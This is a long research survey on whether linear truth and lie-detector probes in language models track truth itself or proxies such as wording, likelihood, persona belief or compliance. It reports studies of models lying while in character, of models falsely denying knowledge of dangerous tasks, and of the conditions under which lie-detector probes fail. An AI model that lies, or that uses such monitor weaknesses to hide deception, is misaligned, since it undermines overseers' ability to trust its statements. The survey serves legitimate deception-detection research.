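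The probe's score therefore depends on more than what a model has learned to say. A claim with consistent supporting detail seems to change the score more than a bare assertion does, as we would expect if the direction reflects how well a claim fits with the rest of the text. However, the two versions differed in wording, and the study covered only twelve facts. In other experiments from the study, the model learned wrong answers to whole sets of questions, and two measures of belief gave conflicting results. The more wrong the answers were, the less the probe distinguished them from correct ones after training, but the model still preferred the correct ones in multiple-choice questions.

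These experiments show that the statements at the "true" end of the direction change with the training text, even when the facts stay the same. But using the experiments as proof that truth probes measure belief would be circular. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief is much the same problem as checking any other belief.

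### Falsehoods that are consistent

Training might favour the truth even when a text contains contradictory answers, because a problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some texts and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

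A model can give the correct solution a higher probability than any single wrong one without favoring correct solutions overall. Suppose it splits its probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. If a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, the correct one gets 50% and each wrong one gets about 4%. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. On this measure, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

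| Parameters | Comparisons won by the correct solution, random errors | Share of the correct solution, random errors | Share of the correct solution, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model gave modestly more probability to correct solutions than to random errors. The smaller models' shares were low because small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, not because they favored errors. No model favored correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. The shares in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and the shares were closer to 50% among solutions of equal length. Models with up to three billion parameters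 showed the same contrast, with shares of about 55% when the errors were random and 50% when they were consistent.

Krestnikov's revised paper withdraws three claims from its first version. One was that the preference for correct solutions grows with the complexity of the false rules. When the text used two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, but its share of the probability didn't change. It won more often only because the model split the remaining probability among more wrong solutions. The paper also withdraws the claims that consistent errors do better than correct solutions and that the preference for truth exists at every model size. The title's idea that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress is now only a motivation for the study.

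The main result has one exception. When a rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, by adding a fixed number, the correct solution kept a 55.6% share in the largest of these models. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. In a further experiment, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, which made the errors less regular but still predictable. The correct solution's share then fell to about 44%, although that solution remained more probable than the particular wrong answer used in training. The outcome therefore seems to depend on whether the model can learn to predict the errors.

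The frequency of the false rule also mattered. When solutions that followed it outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the false solution won 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it won 90%. The result for consistent errors also held on Wikipedia paragraphs in which "Japan" replaced every "France" and "Tokyo" replaced every "Paris".

Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs and didn't look for truth directions. If false examples in the four-token world always used a second fixed set of attributes instead of random ones, knowing T would still save H(ρ) bits, so separating the two kinds of example would help prediction just as much. But at ρ = 0.5, nothing in the text would mark one set as the true one. A direction found in such a model would probably separate two consistent bodies of text, and only someone who could compare them with the facts would know which end to label "true".

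In these accounts, a statement counts as "true" if it is frequent in the training text, consistent with the rest of it, or typical of sources that are right about other things. For simple facts about cities and translations, such statements are nearly always actually true. A truth direction of this kind comes from regularities in text, as the directions in word vectors do. But no single word indicates the variable it encodes, and a model can compute that variable only by comparing a statement with what it has learned from others. A direction can therefore come from text statistics and still encode an abstract variable. Whether its origin also determines what it represents is a separate question.

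## What would show that a direction stands for a concept?

Asking whether a direction encodes a concept or word statistics combines a question about its origin (what in the training produced it) with one about its content (what scores along it depend on). The proofs about co-occurrence concern origin and don't settle content, since a direction learned from text could still follow the truth, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis suggests.

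### Three hypotheses about content

Under the surface hypothesis, the score tracks a surface regularity, such as familiar wording or high likelihood. Under the proxy hypothesis, it tracks a latent variable that usually accompanies the concept, such as whether a reliable source would assert the statement. Under the concept hypothesis, it tracks the concept itself, so the score would change if the truth of a statement changed while its wording and apparent source stayed the same.

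| Direction | Surface hypothesis | Proxy hypothesis | Concept hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The wording is familiar or likely | A reliable source would assert it | The statement is true |
| Harmfulness | The request contains alarming words | The request resembles ones that the model learned to refuse | Fulfilling the request would cause harm |
| Sycophancy | The answer contains praise or "you're right" | The answer is of a kind that users approve of | The answer agrees regardless of the merits |

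The hypotheses make different predictions only for sentences that have some of these properties but not others. "Humans have five senses" is familiar and appears in textbooks, but it isn't clearly true, since people also sense balance and temperature. It should score high under the surface and proxy hypotheses, and lower under the concept hypothesis if the model has learned about the other senses.

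Each hypothesis is about one direction in one model, over a certain range of text. Mixtures are also possible. For example, a score could depend partly on truth and partly on likelihood.

### Can a system trained on text represent the world?

Some researchers think that origin does determine content. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict linguistic form can't learn meaning. According to course slides from the University of Washington, they define form as what one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only form, so on their view more text can't supply the other side of the relation. Their argument implies that a direction might separate true sentences from false ones but couldn't stand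 for truth, which depends on how sentences relate to the world.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the opposite view in 2022, arguing that a representation's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it interacts with other representations in the same system. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that this theory applies more easily to properties of text than to properties of the world. A sentence alone determines whether its subject is singular, but whether "Paris is in France" is true also depends on where Paris is. For properties of the world, the theory needs to explain how representations refer to things. One proposal is that training after the next-word stage helps establish reference by giving models tasks that involve the world.

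Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we can't infer how a system does something from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured reproduction, they note, yet people track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish two objections that are easy to confuse, and reject both. The first is that next-word training rules out representing the world. The second is that memorization and shallow shortcuts explain everything the models do. The second objection, which experiments can test, is close to the surface hypothesis.

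What training rewarded still has some bearing on what a direction represents. On one theory Harding discusses, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this helps explain how the system performs a function that learning or selection has stabilized. But a function learned from text could require the model to tell true statements from false ones.

Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, anyone who uses the score needs to know whether it depends on the wording, the apparent source or the facts. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. Applied to a truth direction, this suggests the proxy hypothesis, which one can test with text that is appropriate but false.

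### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, and a test for each.

The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. A probe tested on new examples can show this. If half of the statements are true, knowing whether a statement is true takes one bit of information. A probe with an average cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on new statements therefore shows that the activations supply at least 0.7 bits, and a better probe might extract more.

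Use requires that the model draws on this information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same results. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the change makes the two words equally likely, the model was using information about singular and plural. If the model instead prefers "was" to "were" as strongly as it had preferred "is" to "are", the change affected something else.

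The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that BERT labels the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of inputs, such as faces. If part of the network represents two different inputs as the same, that error can help explain a wrong final answer.

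Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong value. But the criterion helps to distinguish the proxy hypothesis from the concept hypothesis. If a direction stands for truth, a high score for a popular myth is an error, and lowering the score should improve the model's factual answers. If the direction stands for "commonly believed", the high score is correct, and lowering it should make the model worse at predicting what people believe.

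Experiments can only approximate Harding's tests, because nobody can check every other property. If two properties nearly always occurred together in the training text, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell designed the first, a small neural network trained on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. To check whether it generalized, they tested it on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this test successfully, then added "not" to some of the statements. The table shows how many statements the probes classified correctly, using activations from three late layers.

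| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Scientific facts, negated | None | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 550 about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | None | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | None | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
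| Companies, negated | Scientific facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

The probes were wrong about less than 20% of the original scientific facts, so if they ignored "not", they would be right about roughly the same share of the negated versions. They were right about around 40%, so the word did affect the scores but didn't reliably reverse them. Training on negated statements about another subject helped only a little, even though the training data then also included the original versions of the test statements.

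Collin Burns and colleagues had designed the other kind of probe, which needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that a set of beliefs should have. If p₊ is the probability that the probe gives to a statement and p₋ the probability it gives to the statement's negation, training minimizes the average of

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes giving every sentence 0.5. But a probe can bring both terms to zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. The probe in the last layer came close to this, giving ordinary sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups separately, but that didn't work here.

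Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that labelled statements can't fully separate truth from other properties. To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most of philosophy and economics. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. Removing every such coincidence would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. Labelling mistakes can even make a probe for the wrong property score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts mistakenly labelled as true the claim that humans have five senses, and a probe for "appears in textbooks" would match that label.

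The problem remains without labels, because "true and commonly believed" satisfies the same consistency condition as "true". For any statement x and property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1.

A probe may also extract correct answers that the model never works out. In one analogy, someone has an uncle whose stock forecasts are always wrong. Reversing the forecasts gives accurate predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or invest based on them.

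The experiments cover one model from 2023, and Marks and Tegmark later improved transfer by adding opposites to the training data. The conceptual argument doesn't depend on that model, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that accuracy on settled statements can't rule out every alternative to truth, not that any of these alternatives is correct. Researchers can test the ones they think of. Still, Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

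### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four standards that a direction can meet to different degrees. The more fully a direction meets them, the more useful it is to call it a representation of belief.

The first is accuracy on questions whose answers we expect the model to know. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs well. It is much harder to check whether its beliefs are reasonable given its training text, though asking only for that might seem fairer.

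Coherence means that the scores of related statements should be logically consistent. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" scores as true, "the dog is to the left of the cup" should too. Two statements joined by "and" should score as true only if each does on its own. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but "the number is even" and "the number is odd" shouldn't both score as true.

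Uniformity means that one way of reading the activations works across subjects. A direction that pointed towards "true" for true statements about cities and towards "false" for true statements about numbers would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. A model could track the truth differently for each subject, but then a direction found with one subject would be useless for the others.

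Use is the hardest standard to test because beliefs, unlike grammatical number, have no fixed effect on a model's output. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are". But a truthful model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs and still write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking the model which to take out into the rain, an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Shifting its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make it choose the newspaper.

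Coherence and uniformity count strongly against the surface hypothesis, because few patterns in wording would hold across so many changes of form and subject. But a direction that stands for "a reliable source would assert this" could meet all four standards. Reliable sources are mostly accurate, seldom contradict themselves and cover every subject, and representing what they would write helps a model predict text. Such a direction would be useful for many purposes but would mislead people when reliable sources are wrong.

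### Does self-reference rule out a truth direction?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe of any kind can exactly capture truth. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. Jansma's version needs four premises:

- The language can describe the probe and its outputs.
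- Its sentences can refer to themselves.
- The probe labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE.
- The labels are always correct.

The sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE" is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if the probe outputs FALSE. The label is wrong either way, so the premises can't all hold. English meets the two conditions on the language, so no probe can label every English sentence correctly.

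This proof is sound, but it guarantees mistakes only on sentences whose truth depends on the probe's own output. Such a sentence needn't mention itself. Suppose one sentence states that the probe labels a second sentence TRUE, and the second states that the probe labels the first one FALSE. The probe can't be right about both. But the truth of "Paris is in France" doesn't depend on the probe, and the proof doesn't rule out a probe that is right about every such sentence.

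The argument also applies to people. Nobody can correctly answer "true" or "false" to the sentence "You will call this sentence false", but this doesn't mean people lack the concept of truth. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three hypotheses over the others.

Jansma also ran a small test whose results fit this narrow reading. A probe trained on 120 sentences with Qwen3.5-4B classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. Its scores for paradoxical sentences were scattered, but it scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 solves only part of the problem. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a truth score of 0.5, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because it would be true if its score were below 0.5 and false otherwise.

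### Is the information in the text, the model or the probe?

Before comparing the hypotheses, researchers need to check that a probe's success depends on what the model has learned. One check is to train a simple classifier on the words alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the wording was enough to predict the labels. A second check is to run the probe on a copy of the model with random weights, whose activations still depend on the words in the input.

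A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

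| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have succeeded largely by memorizing words. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. For a truth probe, one could give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. High selectivity would make memorization a less likely explanation, but it wouldn't show which property the probe detects.

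In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual procedure by predicting activations from a list of features. They remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If two features are correlated, this shows how much each improves the prediction beyond what the other provides.

Adding grammatical features to word vectors improved the prediction of BERT's activations, so the activations contained grammatical information that those word vectors could not explain. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with only 70.3%, but speech-sound features accounted for more of the activations than the speaker's identity did. A probe can therefore identify a property accurately even when that property accounts for little of the activations.

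One could include likelihood, apparent source and truth as features and check whether truth adds anything beyond the other two. The answer would depend on which other features were included and how well they were measured. The method also finds only correlations, so it can't show that the model uses a feature.

### Tests that separate the hypotheses

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a truth direction. It assumes that the model knows the relevant facts.

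| Test | Surface hypothesis | Proxy hypothesis | Concept hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the words alone | About as accurate as the probe, if the pattern is in the wording | Less accurate, unless style reveals the source | Less accurate, if true and false statements use the same words |
| Untrained model | Similar accuracy for patterns in wording, lower for likelihood | Much lower accuracy | Much lower accuracy |
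| Control task with random labels | No distinctive prediction, but a high score means the probe could have memorized words | No distinctive prediction | No distinctive prediction |
| Paraphrase | Score changes with the wording | Score is stable unless the new style suggests a different source | Score is stable |
| Negation | Score doesn't reliably reverse | Score reverses | Score reverses |
| "A and B", with only B false | Score depends on the words in both parts | Scores as false | Scores as false |
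| True statements in unlikely wording | Score as false | Score as true, if the source seems reliable | Score as true |
| Errors that reliable sources repeat | Score as true, if familiar | Score as true | Score as false |
| Training on many texts that present a claim as a hoax | Claim moves towards true | Little change | Little change |
| Removing the direction | Mainly affects the choice of wording | Affects predictions of what such sources would write | Worsens any task that depends on the facts, including ones that don't ask what is true |

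Paraphrase, negation and logical combination mostly test the surface hypothesis. To separate the proxy and concept hypotheses, researchers need to test on data in which truth and the proxy conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* calls for training probes on such data as well. Errors that reliable sources share are difficult to use, because if nothing the model has learned contradicts an error, even a direction for truth would score it as true.

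For a similar reason, implanting a false claim through persuasive documents doesn't distinguish the hypotheses well, since all three predict that the claim's score will rise if the model comes to believe it. The hoax test is more informative because it makes a claim more frequent without making it more credible.

Removal tests are convincing only if removing the direction changes little else. If a direction combines truth with fluency, removing it could damage factual answers because it damages all answers. Harding therefore requires that other probes give nearly the same results after the removal.

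### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe can fail even if the model has the concept. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question three common assumptions about where and how a model stores truth.

One assumption behind probing is that true and false lie at opposite ends of a single axis. A probe with only two outputs labels every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it or the statement is about an invented place. Another assumption is that human labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau can't have learned that, so the probe's mistake may reflect missing information about one city. The last assumption is that the information is stored at the final token. In "Boston is in the US.", it could be stored at "US" and not at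 the full stop.

The information may also have a form that the probe can't detect. Suppose two true statements have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so difference in means gives no direction, and no linear probe can classify all four correctly. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one, and a later layer could compute something similar.

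Finally, a probe may learn a confounder even when the activations also contain information about truth. The failures on "not" don't show that LLaMA 30B couldn't handle negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes sometimes did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true. In those cases, the model had information that the probes missed.

Removing a direction can also have no effect for reasons unrelated to the concept, since, as Harding notes, other parts of the network may compensate. To provide evidence that a model lacks a concept, researchers would have to show that probes fail to find it and that the model answers incorrectly across many ways of asking. Even then, a model that had the concept but concealed it could give the same wrong answers.

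## Do truth and deception probes still work when truth is separated from what usually accompanies it?

When an AI assistant says the Moon landing was real, its answer is true. It is also the answer the model was most likely to give, the one its usual persona believes, and the one it was trained to give. Researchers have built tests in which truth conflicts with one of these other properties. Many existing probes fail these tests, and some score nearly every false answer as more truthful than the true one. But a probe can do much better if its training data includes similar conflicts.

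### Answers from conspiracy theorists and medieval physicians

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, in one short sentence each time, for a total of 8,916 answers. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) described a helpful assistant for one answer and, for the other, one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. The prompts did not tell the models what to answer. When asked about the 1969 Moon landing, the assistant replied that it was real, while the conspiracy theorist replied that the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

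Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as an answer that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the helpful assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. They count such an answer as a lie even if it suits a character the model is playing, because a false claim can mislead a user either way. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the default belief and the truth are the same throughout the data.

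You can tell which of these answers are false from the system prompt alone, so a probe could succeed by detecting the conspiracy theorist's prompt without assessing the answer. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after that prompt, as if the model had given both in that role, so that only the answers differed.

They built three further tests in which truth conflicts with one other property:

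- **Likelihood.** In a quiz with questions such as whether 11 is a prime number, wrong answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model considers another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt states that the answer may agree or disagree with her, so the true answer, 42, contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction.
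- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

The researchers tested eight existing linear probes and an adapted version of one. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for six of these and for a new probe, with true answers as the positive cases.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
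|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
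| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the existing probes look reliable with separate prompts, but three of those in the table score below chance with the shared prompt. The text that the researchers inserted into the conversation doesn't explain this, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when they placed both answers after the helpful assistant's prompt instead.

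Almost every existing probe ranks answers backwards on the compliance test, with incorrect answers above correct ones. The one exception, with an AUROC of 0.956, is a probe that scored only 0.196 with separate prompts and so tends to rank answers backwards anyway. An AUROC near 0 means that obeying the instruction raised the probe's score by more than being correct did, so the probe may still respond to truth. An answer in the wrong brackets is also unlikely, but this can't fully explain the result, because the probe trained on statements in chat format scored 1.000 when truth conflicted with likelihood and only 0.105 when truth conflicted with compliance.

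Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this link comes from training. Developers train assistants to be honest, so a dishonest answer is also a kind of disobedience, and a model may represent the two similarly. They did not test this explanation directly.

### A probe trained on conflicting data

The new probe is also linear and was trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training data consists of questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, even though "Yes" breaks the instruction and the model gives "No" more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. A probe that relied on instruction-following or likelihood would get these examples wrong.

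The researchers started from a standard truth probe and made one change at a time.

| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | Shared character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, read at the token that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to answer incorrectly added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

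Much of the improvement with the shared prompt came from reading the activation at a better place. The conflicting examples then removed most of the remaining errors and reversed the result on compliance. They mattered more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored 0.215 with the shared prompt and the new probe scored 0.988.

These results are good evidence that a single direction can encode the assistant's default belief while the model plays a character who disagrees. A surface pattern is unlikely to explain all of them. Answers by the assistant and by a conspiracy theorist differ in style as well as in truth, so style may have helped separate them in the persona test. But the two answers in the Nora test differ only in the number, and the new probe separated them perfectly.

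In the persona data, the truth never differs from what the assistant would say, so the results can't show which of the two the direction follows. The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are also less impressive than they look, because the training data targeted those two confounders, though not persona belief.

Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have caused the low score. The new probe also wasn't always the best. On Gemma 3 with the shared prompt, it scored 0.900, while the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.934.

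The new probe did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training text describes such fictional worlds at length and consistently, so facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. This would fit Krestnikov's finding that models don't favour correct solutions over errors that follow a consistent rule.

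### How far a role moves the truth score

Playing a role could also change what the model represents as true, and a probe that followed the role would then be detecting a real change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five typical characters from the past. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Since both kinds of statement are false, any difference between them comes from the role.

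A system prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it shifted the truth scores only slightly. For all 15 characters, statements the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than those the character would have rejected, but the two groups' scores remained close.

The researchers also trained models in three ways. The first was finetuning on answers given in character. The second was Open Character Training, a more elaborate method in which the model also learns from descriptions of the character's worldview. The third was training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general (called emergent misalignment). The table shows how far false statements rose on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. It also shows how often the model defended a false claim when challenged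 and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its rise in truth score is only for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider range of claims. Still, the general pattern suggests that the probe measures more than what the model says. Models finetuned on in-character answers spoke convincingly as the character, but their truth scores hardly moved, and they usually gave up the character's false beliefs under pressure. Within these models, statements with higher truth scores were also more likely to survive a challenge,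 but the correlation was weak (0.21).

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In their main experiments, they put each statement in the user's message, so those results don't show how the probe would score a falsehood the model produced itself. They report similar results with the statement in the model's turn. On Llama, this largely agrees with von Klinski and colleagues, who measured 0.885 for a probe trained on plain statements and found that the character's prompt barely affected it.

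### Negation and familiar pairs

The early truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on sentences containing "not". In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that truth is represented in a plane with two directions. One direction separates true from false in all sentences. Along the other, true and false sentences swap sides when they contain a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns a mixture of the two directions.

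An invented example shows the effect. Suppose four sentences have these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

The difference in means on the first two sentences is the direction (2, 3), which ranks the false negated sentence above the true one. On the last two sentences alone, it is (2, −3). Adding the two directions gives (4, 0), which points the same way as (1, 0) and ranks all four sentences correctly.

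*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated statements. The combined direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

The second direction looks much like a measure of word association. In the example, the second number is 3 for both sentences that name Paris and France and −3 for both that name Paris and Japan, whether or not they contain "not". The general formula gives the same result, because subtracting the direction for negated sentences from the one for affirmative sentences compares all sentences that name the correct pair with all those that name the wrong pair. Vicidomini calls this the polarity direction, but a direction for familiar pairings would behave the same way.

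In Vicidomini's model, the polarity direction was also stronger than the truth direction. The directions from affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, which is negative only when the part that reverses between them is larger than the part they share. When Vicidomini mixed both kinds of sentence, the strongest pattern in the differences between true and false versions aligned closely with the polarity direction (cosine 0.959) and hardly at all with the truth direction (0.157). Both kinds of information were present, but a probe trained on affirmative sentences alone mostly picked up the polarity direction.

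But separating truth from negation doesn't produce a general lie detector. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used this idea to build a two-dimensional probe, trained it on honest and deceptive answers, and tested it on four other kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Its AUROC averaged 0.48. It did worst, at about 0.14, when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Safety training probably encourages such denials, so the probe's scores may again reflect compliance more than truth. New probes trained and tested within each dataset reached 0.75 to 1.00, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers in each setting, but the first probe's direction didn't transfer to the other kinds of lie.

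### The same statement in unusual words

Paraphrase mainly tests the surface hypothesis. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested truth probes this way in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered them in the style of Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match.

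They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To check that perplexity reflects the training text, they used OLMo models, whose training data is public. Perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

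The probes' AUROC fell as perplexity rose in all four model families and on all four main datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes started at 0.96 or higher on simple true-or-false statements. AUROC fell about four times as steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, as on these statements. It also fell on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in the ordinary test.

Most studies of this kind train a probe on ordinary sentences and test it on unusual ones, so the probe could fail simply because it learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, and these also performed worse, which means that true and false statements had become less separated in the activations themselves.

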